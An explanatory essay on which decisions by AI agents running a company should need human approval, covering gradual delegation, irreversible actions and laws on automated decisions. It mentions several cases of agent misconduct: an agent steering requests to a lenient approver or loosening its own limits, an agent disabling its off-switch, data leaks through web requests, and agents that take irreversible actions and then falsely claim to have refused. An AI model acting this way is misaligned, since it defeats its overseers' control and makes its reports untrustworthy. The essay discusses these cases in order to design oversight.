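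Issuing shares can change who controls a company without changing its business. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq generally require a shareholder vote before a company issues new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing ones, with exceptions for public offerings and for some sales at market price. Suppose one owner holds 60 million of the freight company's 100 million shares. If the company issues 20 million new shares to somebody else, the first owner holds exactly half of the 120 million shares and can no longer win a vote alone, even if the company received a fair price for the new shares.

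Britain has moved away from shareholder votes on large deals. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK-listed companies, set out new rules in its *Primary Markets Effectiveness Review* (2024). Since 29 July 2024, a company making a transaction of 25% or more of its own size has had to notify the market but no longer needs shareholder approval, according to A&O Shearman's *FCA publishes final UK listing rules for commercial companies*. The FCA also stopped using profit to measure a transaction's size, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *UK listing reforms radical reset to take effect on 29 July 2024* (2024).

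Britain changed the rules partly to modernize its stock markets and compete better for listings (Norton Rose Fulbright, *FCA confirms most significant changes to the UK listing regime in decades*, 2024). The new rules rely more on disclosure and on investors talking to the companies they own, according to A&O Shearman (2024), which expected some unhappiness about the lost protections.

Shareholders still vote on reverse takeovers, in which a company acquires a business so large or so different that the acquirer effectively becomes a new company. According to *Final listing rules* (2024), they also vote on removing the company from the exchange and on selling new shares at a discount. So the regulator removed the vote for deals that were merely large but kept it for some decisions that change what shareholders own or how easily they can sell it.

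An AI-run organization could divide its decisions in a similar way, requiring notice for large but familiar transactions and approval for changes to the organization. Notice only helps if someone can respond in time. Shareholders who dislike an announced deal can pressure the directors or sell their shares, but the freight company's owners gain little from a message about a contract that an agent signed four seconds earlier.

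### Goals, permissions, approvers and approval rules

Editing a text file can change an organization run by AI agents as much as selling the main business changes a company run by people. If somebody changes the instructions for the freight company's pricing agents from "maximize profit" to "maximize the number of trucks on the road", no money moves and the company owns the same assets, but within a month it might be hauling freight at a loss all over the country.

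IMDA distinguishes between the actions an agent can take, which depend on its tools and permissions, and its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. Changes to either belong on a list of fundamental decisions. An agent that could only read the bank account has a different role in the company once it can make payments. An agent that followed a fixed procedure may do quite different things with the same tools if it is told to use its own judgment.

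Control over who approves requests matters at least as much. Conrad Black controlled Hollinger International and had chosen its outside directors, several of whom were his friends. An investigation later concluded that the company had paid Black, his associates and his holding company more than $30 million without proper authorization. An agent could get a similar result without appointing anyone. If it can decide who receives each request, and it learns that one of the freight company's five approvers says yes more often than the others, it can in effect choose its approver by sending requests to that person. The owners should therefore control how the software assigns requests, as well as the approvers' appointment, pay and dismissal.

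The approval rule also has to cover changes to itself. An agent that can raise the payment threshold from $50,000 to $5 million can escape almost every financial check. Less obvious changes have the same effect, such as renaming a type of payment so that it no longer triggers approval, or letting an action go ahead if nobody answers within an hour.

Taken literally, this would cover far too much, because agents may adjust one another's instructions hundreds of times a day. In its advice on managing such changes, IMDA warns that small ones can have outsized effects, especially in complex systems, so the length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. It would be more useful to require approval when a change lets agents do something they could not do before, or lets something go ahead that would previously have waited for a person. Changes that only restrict agents could mostly take effect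 at once, much as Delaware directors may abandon a sale without another vote. But some restrictions deserve approval too, such as removing an approver's access to the payment records, because this gives the agents more freedom.

### Losing control through many small delegations

A list of fundamental changes catches sudden changes better than gradual ones. Suppose the freight company's agents may pay up to $5,000 without approval, and every week somebody raises the limit by 5% to save time. No single increase looks important, but after 52 weeks the limit is about $63,000, more than twelve times the original, though nobody decided to raise it that much. To catch this, the software has to compare each proposed limit with the last one the owners deliberately set, not with last week's.

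Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of whole economies, cultures and states without any AI system seizing power. They think institutions serve people partly because of deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need human workers. Once AI replaces those workers, the deliberate acts also lose much of their force. A strike, for instance, achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers.

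A firm that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to a competitor that hands control to faster and cheaper AI, so each firm has a reason to delegate a little more even if all of them would prefer to stop. Once people lose control in one place, it is harder to keep elsewhere, because companies that profit from automation can use their money to influence governments and public opinion.

Quillen drew nearly the opposite conclusion about gradual change. He worried less about a company that evolves over years than about one that sells its whole business in a "one transaction revolution", because slow change gives shareholders time to intervene. Signal had announced its move away from oil and changed its name in 1968 to reflect it. Which conclusion holds depends on whether the people in charge notice gradual change and can still stop it. Signal's shareholders could read about the change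 in the annual report, while the freight company's owners would have to find theirs among 50,000 actions a day.

One objection is that institutions check each other, since governments regulate companies and voters replace governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that institutions can also influence each other harmfully, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape both policy and public attitudes. Relying on one institution to correct another can also move the problem from one to the other. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. This reply shows that checks can fail, but not how often they would.

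*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the argument's assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. A long interruption would give institutions time to adapt, which matters for predictions about civilization but much less for a single company. The freight company has already handed nearly all its work to AI, and its owners could lose track of it even if AI never improved again.

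A harder objection to answer is that people are difficult to control too. Hollinger International had human employees and distinguished directors, and its shareholders still lost tens of millions of dollars to the man in charge. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI systems do not take bribes or build their own power bases if people can control them. An owner who replaces wilful managers with AI agents might therefore end up with more control, but only if the agents are obedient and the owner still understands the business well enough to give sensible instructions.

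The argument also rests on a chain of plausible mechanisms rather than on measurements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and the amount of money these systems spend unsupervised. A company could work out both from its own records. If the freight company's agents spent $2 million a month without review in January and $9 million in June, with no growth in the business, its owners would have reason to ask what had changed.

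Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions as one remedy, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the more a company gains by evading it. This favours requiring human approval for changes to the organization. If ten such changes a week reach the freight company's five approvers, each person has two to consider, and a competitor that skipped the step would save almost nothing. Requiring approval for every payment above $5,000 would cost far more and would probably be the first limit dropped when business was bad.

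### Approving a policy and approving one application

Changes to goals and permissions matter so much because agents apply them repeatedly. The freight company carries a million consignments a year at an average price of $200. Suppose an agent proposes a new way of rounding prices that lowers each one by $1.50. The change is negligible on a single consignment, but over a year it costs the company $1.5 million, a quarter of its profit. A trigger that checks one price at a time will never stop it.

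A policy also concentrates risk. If agents set a million prices a year separately, each with a 1% chance of being $1.50 too low, they would make about 10,000 mistakes and lose about $15,000. In nearly every year the loss would be within $300 of that figure, because good and bad luck average out over so many cases. If a single pricing policy instead has a 1% chance of undercharging all million consignments by $1.50 each, the expected loss is still $15,000, but the company loses either nothing or $1.5 million. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of outcomes, is larger by a factor of 1,000, the square root of a million.

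The approver needs different information as well. A single refund comes with a complaint to read and photographs to look at, but somebody who approves a refund policy has to imagine customers who haven't complained yet. If the policy treats one case in 10,000 very badly, it will do so about 100 times in a million cases, but an approver who reads 50 randomly chosen cases has a 0.5% chance of seeing one. It would be better for software to run the proposed policy on last year's cases and show the approver those where the result changes most. The policy also needs a way for unusual cases to reach a person, since nobody will foresee all of them.

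Despite these difficulties, approving policies is the only way five people can have much influence over 50,000 actions a day. Investment funds listed in the UK use a similar arrangement. Their managers buy and sell within an investment policy, and need approval from the regulator and the shareholders to change it materially, according to Mondaq's *Significant changes for funds in final rules*. Shareholders' control depends on how specific the policy is, because a fund already allowed to buy anything would never need their approval to change what it buys.

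People can also approve a policy without realizing it. Tencent's CodeBuddy lets users permanently approve a shell command for a project. This option looks like part of an ordinary request about one command, but choosing it sets a rule for every later use. Replacing the AI model behind an agent is also a policy change that is easy to miss, because the new model may apply the same written instructions differently in every case. Both deserve as much scrutiny as a new policy.

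An approver who is unsure about a policy can limit how many cases it covers before it comes back for review. If the new rounding rule covers only the first 10,000 consignments, it can cost the company at most about $15,000 in lost revenue, and the results will be ready in two and a half working days. This suits prices, where mistakes soon appear in the accounts. It would work badly for a policy of servicing the trucks' brakes less often, because the only visible effect for a year or more might be the money saved.

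## Irreversible decisions

People have to stop an irreversible mistake before it happens, because they can't correct it afterwards. If an agent deletes the only record of what customers owe, the freight company may never get it back. By contrast, the company can soon repeal a new pricing rule that goes wrong and lose little.

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it costs a lot compared with what is at stake. Some effects are physically permanent, such as a driver's death in a truck with bad brakes. Others can be undone, but only at great expense. For example, a company could reopen a depot that an agent had closed, but it would have to find new premises and hire new staff. If $5 million was at stake in the decision, the closure would be reversible if reopening cost $20,000, but irreversible if it cost $3 million.

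The law can also reverse an action without reversing its effects. Suppose an agent emails one customer's shipping plans to that customer's competitor. A court might order the competitor to delete the file and pay damages, but the competitor's managers would still know the plans.

### What it takes to undo an action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have fully recorded that state. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A company's books show exactly what it paid, but a payment usually fails the second condition because only the recipient or a bank can return the money.

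They sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested rule. The examples here are from the freight company.

| Class | Can the earlier state return? | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing changes | Reading a delivery schedule | Act |
| R1 | Yes, exactly | Editing a private route plan after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Nearly, at a known and limited cost | Booking a haulier that charges $50 to cancel | Ask, or stay within a budget that a person has approved |
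| R3 | Only with a person's help or unlimited effort | Changing another agent's access rights | Ask every time |
| R4 | No | Sending a customer's plans to a competitor | Never act alone |

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents use, with help from AI, and put 21.5% of them in R4. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, again with AI suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. The sample included every tool in the disputed middle classes, R1 and R2, so the full list may be more reliable than the sample suggests, but the disagreements were about basic questions, such as whether to assume that an outsider has seen the change.

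An action's class can also depend on the circumstances. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web page, closed the tab without saving and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain-text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in a box that allowed formatting.

### The value of keeping an option open

An economic argument for taking extra care over irreversible decisions goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). In its example, retold in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008), the authorities can preserve a virgin redwood forest or let loggers clear it. If they wait, they can learn more about the benefits of each choice and still allow logging later. Logging now would remove the option to preserve the forest, so they should count that loss against logging.

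Henry developed the same idea in another 1974 paper. The OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of what one learns by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose an agent at the freight company wants to sign a long lease on a cold-storage warehouse. There is a 60% chance that a food producer will build a factory nearby. The company will gain $100,000 from the lease if the producer builds the factory and lose $120,000 if it doesn't. The producer will announce its decision next month, and the landlord will hold the warehouse until then for $5,000.

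| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign now, with no way out | 0.6 × $100,000 − 0.4 × $120,000 | $12,000 |
| Wait, and sign only if the factory is coming | 0.6 × $100,000 − $5,000 | $55,000 |
| Sign now, with a right to cancel that limits the total loss to $10,000 | 0.6 × $100,000 − 0.4 × $10,000 | $56,000 |

An agent that checked only whether the lease was profitable on average would sign at once and give up $43,000 of expected value. Waiting is worthwhile when the chance of a bad result, multiplied by the loss that remains after undoing the decision, is greater than the cost of waiting. In this example, signing at once would be better if the company could cancel the lease for less than $12,500 in total.

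An action that can be undone is reversible in practice only if someone is likely to notice the mistake in time. If the company misses the cancellation deadline, it loses the full $120,000. With a 10% chance of missing it, signing now is worth only $51,600, and waiting is better again. Signing now is better only if the company would cancel successfully at least about 98% of the time.

The argument supports delay only if somebody will learn something useful in the meantime. If the producer never announced its plans, paying $5,000 to wait a month would just reduce the lease's value to $7,000. Human approval has the same limitation, because an approver who sees only the agent's summary may know no more than the agent did. The owners might still want a person to make the decision.

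Sometimes the only way to learn is to act. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's model assumes information will arrive whether or not anyone develops the land. A factory announcement fits this assumption, but the freight company may have to offer night deliveries to learn whether customers will pay for them.

### One-way doors and irreplaceable losses

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, offered a simpler version of this advice for managers in a letter to shareholders quoted by Farnam Street, a blog about decision-making. He called consequential decisions that are impossible or nearly impossible to reverse "one-way doors" and said people should make them slowly and consult widely. Most decisions are "two-way doors", which people can go back through if they don't like the result.

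Bezos wanted capable individuals or small groups to make reversible ("two-way") decisions quickly, according to Old School Value's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett's?*. He thought large companies tend to use their slowest process for every decision, which makes them needlessly cautious and less inventive. Companies that use a fast process for irreversible decisions, he wrote, fail before they get large. This is one executive's experience, and Bezos acknowledged some survivorship bias.

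The distinction is useful for approval rules because it discourages needless reviews. But it combines whether people can undo a decision with how much the decision matters. In a later letter, Amazon defined a two-way door as a decision with "few (if any) ramifications" after going back. A week-long shutdown of the freight company's booking system would be easy to end, but the customers who left during that week might not return.

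The economists' argument also leaves out some of what people mean by an irreversible loss. Sunstein, an American legal scholar, distinguishes the value of flexibility from the loss of something unique. When a species dies out, people regret losing an option they might have used later, but they also feel that no sum of money could replace the species. Sunstein doesn't mean that such things are infinitely valuable, and the idea of a unique loss gives no formula for how much to spend on preventing it.

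For the freight company, the two ideas could lead to different triggers. Calculating option value works well for the warehouse lease but badly for a crate of family letters that an agent wants to destroy because nobody has collected it, since the letters might have a market value of $20. A list of irreplaceable items that agents may not destroy without approval would protect the letters better.

### How AI researchers tried to measure irreversibility

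In the late 2010s, AI researchers looked for a general measure of irreversible damage so that they could train agents to avoid harm that nobody had thought to forbid. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues give the examples of an agent that shouldn't break a vase to cross a room faster and an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible actions would prevent both, but a penalty could discourage the agent from breaking the vase while still leaving the omelette worth making.

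The simplest penalty for irreversible actions depends on whether the agent can still return to its starting state. With this penalty, an agent that breaks one vase is penalized as much as one that breaks a hundred. The agent also has a reason to stop people from taking irreversible actions. In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents with this kind of penalty took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.

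Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the agent's situation after each action with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing at that step. Their measure, relative reachability, covers every possible state of the world:

*penalty = average over all states of max(reachability after doing nothing − reachability after acting, 0)*

Reachability runs from 0 for a state the agent can never reach to 1 for a state it can certainly reach. Suppose a simulated room has 100 states, all reachable if the agent does nothing. Pushing a box along the floor leaves 95 reachable, while pushing it into a corner, where it gets stuck, leaves 60. The penalties are the shares of states lost, 0.05 and 0.40, even if the agent can't restore the exact starting position in either case.

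Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals:

*adjusted reward = reward − λ × (total change in ability to pursue the other goals ÷ total ability after doing nothing)*

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. The other goals can be random because many goals depend on the same things. For example, breaking a factory's equipment interferes with almost any plan for the factory. In small simulated worlds, five random goals were enough to get useful results.

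Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. The simplest version of their agent still disabled the switch, because it compared effects only one step ahead and the shutdown would have come later.

These measures are hard to use in a real company because nobody can list every state the freight company might be in, or calculate how well it could pursue 30 random goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) avoids calculating performance on random goals by using scores from overseers such as smaller AI models. A human approver could apply the basic idea without any calculation by asking which of the company's plausible plans an action would rule out. For example, selling one truck would rule out almost none of them, while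 surrendering the operating licence would rule out nearly all.

### Recent tests with language-model agents

More recent work relies on people to describe which tools' actions can be undone and what is lost in undoing them. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies what happens when users change their minds while an agent is working. It shows that a better planner or a more capable model cannot remove the loss from an irreversible step that the agent has already taken. This follows almost directly from the paper's definitions, but in practice it means that the only remedies are to change the tools or take irreversible steps later.

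Zhai and colleagues also tested a method that goes back only to the first step that conflicts with the new instructions. Across 1,008 runs with simulated tools, its results were about as good as those from starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. So knowing which steps are reversible can save work as well as prevent harm.

A stricter approach is to block any action that can't be undone well. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) presents a gate that searches for a series of undo steps before it lets an agent change anything. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1, and the series gets the score of its weakest step. The gate refuses the action if that score is below 0.80.

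Researchers tested a gate that refuses every action without an undo, using six AI models on customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Average task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, the gate helped the four weaker models but made the two strongest ones worse, and retail scores fell for five of the six models. Task scores don't measure how much harm the gate prevented, so this isn't a full test of its value. The results do suggest that competent agents get less done when every action without an undo is refused. Sending those actions to a person for approval would avoid some of the lost work but would take up that person's time.

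### Trivial losses, costly delays and long chains

In the literal sense, every action is irreversible. In Sunstein's example, a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. A rule therefore has to state what must be restorable, by when and at what cost. The freight company could call a booking reversible if it can cancel within 24 hours for less than $50, a definition that software can apply.

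Many irreversible actions don't matter. Sunstein mentions losing a wisdom tooth. An AI agent's equivalent is emailing a customer that a truck will be ten minutes late. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme puts deliberately sending content to outsiders in the strictest class, even if the agent can delete the message afterwards. Applied literally, that would stop most customer service. Irreversibility works best as one condition among several for requiring approval, because it makes serious harms worse but leaves trivial ones trivial. The company could let routine notices go out without approval and require it for messages that admit liability or contain another customer's data.

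Delay and refusal can also have irreversible effects. Sunstein observes that people often face irreversible losses whichever option they choose. For example, cutting the use of fossil fuels to limit climate change may increase dependence on nuclear power, which also has permanent risks.

Suppose a refrigeration unit fails at night on a truck carrying $40,000 of fish. An agent proposes selling the load immediately for $20,000, because it will be worthless by morning. IMDA recommends refusing actions by default when approvers are unreachable. That default is sensible for deleting an archive, but refusing this sale would lose $20,000. The rule should set a default for each kind of action and favor whatever keeps more options open. If a nearby cold store can take the fish for $500, the agent could put them there until an approver wakes up.

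The hardest case is a series of steps that can each be reversed alone but not all together. Suppose an agent drops one haulier a week to save money. Any one of them would return for a small fee soon afterwards, but after a year most have sold their trucks or signed with a rival. Checking only the least reversible step would miss this, because every step looks safe. If the company had to undo 20 steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, it would have only a 12% chance of undoing them all. As with gradual rises in a payment limit, the software should look back to the last position that a person approved and check whether the company could still return to it.

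Harmless steps can also combine into one serious action. Reading a customer's file changes nothing, and fetching a web page is routine, but an agent can leak the file by putting its contents in the web request. Waghmare and Sufi built a gate that treats any possible outgoing channel as irreversible once an agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their gate would have stopped all 29 actions, while a rule that required approval for changes but not for reading would have stopped 18. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the other rule. Stopping 11 more actions justifies the nine additional requests, although all 11 depend on treating web requests as a possible leak.

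### Making actions reversible

An organization can often remove the need for approval by making an action reversible. The simplest method is a delay. When an agent deletes a customer archive, the software could move the archive to a locked folder for 30 days before destroying it. Emails could wait ten minutes, and payments could wait until the end of the day. The agent continues with its other work, and the action goes ahead unless somebody objects.

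A delay protects the company only if a person or another program is likely to find the mistake before the delay ends. If a supplier usually takes 45 days to complain about a missing payment, holding payments for one day will do little to catch false bank details unless software checks the details during that day.

Backups work well for private files and databases, but restoring a backup can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then edited a different paragraph and tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, this method made no change, so a person would have to settle the conflict.

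Backups may also prevent few approval requests. In the ordinary runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, saving copies of files would have reduced the number of requests from 1,904 to 1,903. Those runs involved few changes to files that met the conditions for a backup. A company whose agents mostly edit documents would probably avoid more requests, but a backup can't undo a sent message or a payment.

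If the company would learn nothing by waiting, it can begin with a small trial. Suppose the act that gains $100,000 or loses $120,000 is a new night service, and a trial at one tenth of the size would show whether it works. The trial itself has an expected value of $1,200. The company then has a 0.6 chance of expanding the service and gaining the other $90,000, which adds $54,000. The total expected value is $55,200, compared with $12,000 for launching the full service at once. This assumes that the trial's results will hold at full size, which they may not if a rival responds only to the larger service.

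Companies can also reduce the need for approvals by changing their agents' tools and workflows. Zhai and colleagues suggest adding ways to cancel or compensate for an action, and arranging work so that irreversible steps come last. An agent planning a large shipment could compare routes, draft contracts and make refundable bookings on its own. A person would then approve one final commitment instead of 20 intermediate steps. For software work, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) points to sandboxes, isolated environments that limit the damage an agent can do. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI can run in a sandbox without approvals.

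All these methods fail if the agents can switch them off. Deleting old backups can make thousands of earlier actions irreversible at once, even though it may look like routine housekeeping. Deleting backups early, shortening a delay or opening a sandbox should therefore need approval, like other changes that loosen control over agents. The freight company should also check the system's own records to see what happened, because *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, found that some agents take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

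## Decisions that affect people outside the organization

A decision can seriously harm someone outside an organization even if it is cheap, routine and easy for the organization to undo. Suppose one of the freight company's agents suspects a haulier's driver of stealing cargo and reports the driver to a list that other freight companies check before hiring. The report costs the company nothing and the agent can withdraw it with one message, but the driver may have lost months of work by then.

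A third party is someone who is affected by an organization's decision but doesn't own, run or work for the organization. Civilians harmed in war are an extreme example. Many laws that protect third parties from automated decisions also protect employees and job applicants, who can be just as powerless.

### Why the organization's own losses are a poor guide

The argument for a separate trigger assumes that organizations set approval thresholds according to what they themselves could lose, and that some decisions harm third parties without their consent, at little loss to the organization. If both are true, these thresholds will miss some very harmful decisions.

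The premise about thresholds is largely true of financial ones, even when owners aren't selfish. An owner who cares about drivers but requires approval only for payments of $50,000 or more still won't be asked to approve the theft report, because it involves no payment. The premise is false for organizations that already count other people's losses, such as a hospital that ranks decisions by their danger to patients.

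The premise about harm needs narrowing. Some third parties are paid to accept a risk, such as a haulier who charges more for a contract that either side can end with 30 days' notice. A rival may lose customers to the freight company's lower prices, but those customers gain, and the company could hardly compete if it needed approval whenever a rival might lose business. The premise is strongest for people who made no agreement with the company, such as other drivers on the road, and for those who had no realistic alternative to its terms.

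Defenders of ordinary thresholds can reply that liability already makes the organization pay for harm to others. If courts made the freight company pay for all the harm it caused, a financial threshold would also count other people's losses. This works fairly well for damaged freight, since the customer knows what broke and who was carrying it.

It works less well for the theft report. If a false report costs the driver $60,000, full compensation would put the company's loss above the $50,000 threshold. But the driver may never learn of the report, or may not be able to afford a lawyer. If only one driver in ten wins compensation, the company's expected cost is $6,000. To restore the full incentive, courts would have to award each successful driver $600,000.

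A company also can't pay more than it has, and the freight company has $40 million. If carrying a chemical load has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $400 million of damage, the expected harm is $40,000, but the owners' expected loss is only $4,000. A $10,000 precaution that removed the danger would be worthwhile for society but not for them. Compulsory insurance can close this gap if it covers enough of the damage and the insurer charges careless companies more.

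Finally, much serious harm is lawful. A bank can usually refuse a loan, or an employer reject an applicant, without owing compensation. Liability therefore reduces the need for human approval where victims can identify the harm, sue and collect, and requiring approval for decisions that affect third parties is most useful where victims can't.

Such a trigger should measure the effect against the circumstances of the person affected. A $3,000 loss is trivial for the freight company but may be a month's income for a driver. Software often has no data on a person's income, so most laws instead list areas where decisions usually matter a great deal, such as jobs, housing and credit.

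### When a score is itself a decision

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, has one of the broadest tests. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them, with no minimum amount of money. Examples in the preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

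Although Article 22 describes a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union treats it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that are authorized by a law with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. So Article 22 normally requires a person to take part before the decision, but under these exceptions human involvement can come afterwards.

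An organization might try to avoid the prohibition by having a person sign whatever the software recommends. The CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023) dealt with a similar problem. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks scores that predict whether people will repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

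Before the ruling, it was unclear whether a credit score could count as a decision, according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023). The Court held that it does when it plays a "determining role" in whether the bank lends. The German court that referred the case said that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank were considered to have made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

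The same reasoning seems to apply to an organization's own agents. If the freight company's agent scores job applicants and an approver rejects nearly everyone with a low score, the score may be the real decision. But frequent agreement is an imperfect test, because an approver who reads every application carefully will also agree with the scores almost every time if they are very accurate.

American federal guidance on hiring avoids this problem by requiring agencies to take extra precautions when an AI system's output is a "principal basis" for a significant decision. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, explains that an output can be a principal basis even when a person formally approves the result. The test is whether the official's own review of the evidence justifies the decision. If the official's written reasons only restate the AI's, the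 AI's output is still the principal basis. Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office, asks for particular care with recommendations against an applicant.

Checking an approver's written reasons is a better test of a single decision than the rate of agreement, but an official in a hurry could ask another AI tool to write reasons that sound independent. An organization could check the written reasons and also occasionally give approvers applications without the score to see whether they reach the same result.

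The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed their position in October 2026 and then prepared to negotiate the final law. The existing Article 22 applies until those talks end.

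### The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by the use their makers intend. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, toys and vehicles, or if its intended use is on a list. The listed uses fall into eight areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox names as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

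In 2026, legislators postponed the start of the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and of those for regulated products to 2 August 2028.

The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). A tool that only sorts job applications by date might be exempt. But a listed system that profiles people, by using their data to assess, for example, their reliability or performance at work, is always high-risk, as the law firm Cuatrecasas points out.

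This approach is awkward for AI agents because one agent can do many kinds of work. The freight company's agent might screen job applicants, which is on the list, as well as plan routes, which is not. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes non-binding draft guidelines under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other documents show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If a company turns an ordinary agent to a high-risk use, the Act can also treat the company as the system's provider, with a provider's duties.

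Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, but being on the high-risk list doesn't mean that a person must approve each decision. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. An employer could meet these requirements while software rejects applicants and a supervisor watches for problems, although Article 22 of the GDPR might forbid the rejections.

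Article 14 does require prior approval in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to agents, which people use because they can work with little supervision.

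### American definitions of important decisions

The White House budget office, OMB, issued guidance in 2025 for federal agencies that use "high-impact AI". AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
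- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including valuable property and classified information.

The American definition of high-impact AI covers more than Article 22 of the GDPR, which protects only individuals. It also includes effects on organizations, and dangers to the public even when nobody can identify a specific victim. The Office of Management and Budget presumes that certain uses are high-impact, such as controlling vehicles that could seriously injure people, but an official can rebut the presumption in writing.

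Agencies must test high-impact AI before they use it, assess its effects, monitor it and provide suitable human oversight. When appropriate, people affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. OMB does not require human approval of every decision, and it notes that waiting for a person would be impractical when an AI safety mechanism has to act immediately.

Colorado's law is narrower. In May 2026 the state replaced an earlier act on "high-risk" AI with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new law applies when automated technology materially influences "consequential decisions" about people in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. Its exclusions include routine scheduling, advertising and fraud prevention, so it might not cover the freight company's theft report.

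After an adverse outcome, a company has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it. The affected person can then ask for human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and consider the primary evidence rather than simply defer to the software. These requirements are demanding, but a company with five approvers and hundreds of requests might argue that it can't reasonably review every case.

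Only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado law, which creates no new right for individuals to sue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and companies must comply with them from January 2027. The rules cover "significant decisions" about finance, housing, education, work and healthcare, but only if technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. Companies must give notice before using the technology and generally let people opt out. In many cases, they don't have to offer an opt-out if they let people appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

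California is stricter about health insurance. Under SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified clinician, not software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

| Rule | Decisions covered | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Before the decision, unless an exception applies |
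| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Decisions by high-risk systems | Oversight during use; prior approval only for remote biometric identification |
| US federal guidance | Decisions based mainly on AI that significantly affect rights, safety or strategic assets | Suitable oversight, with review or appeal afterwards |
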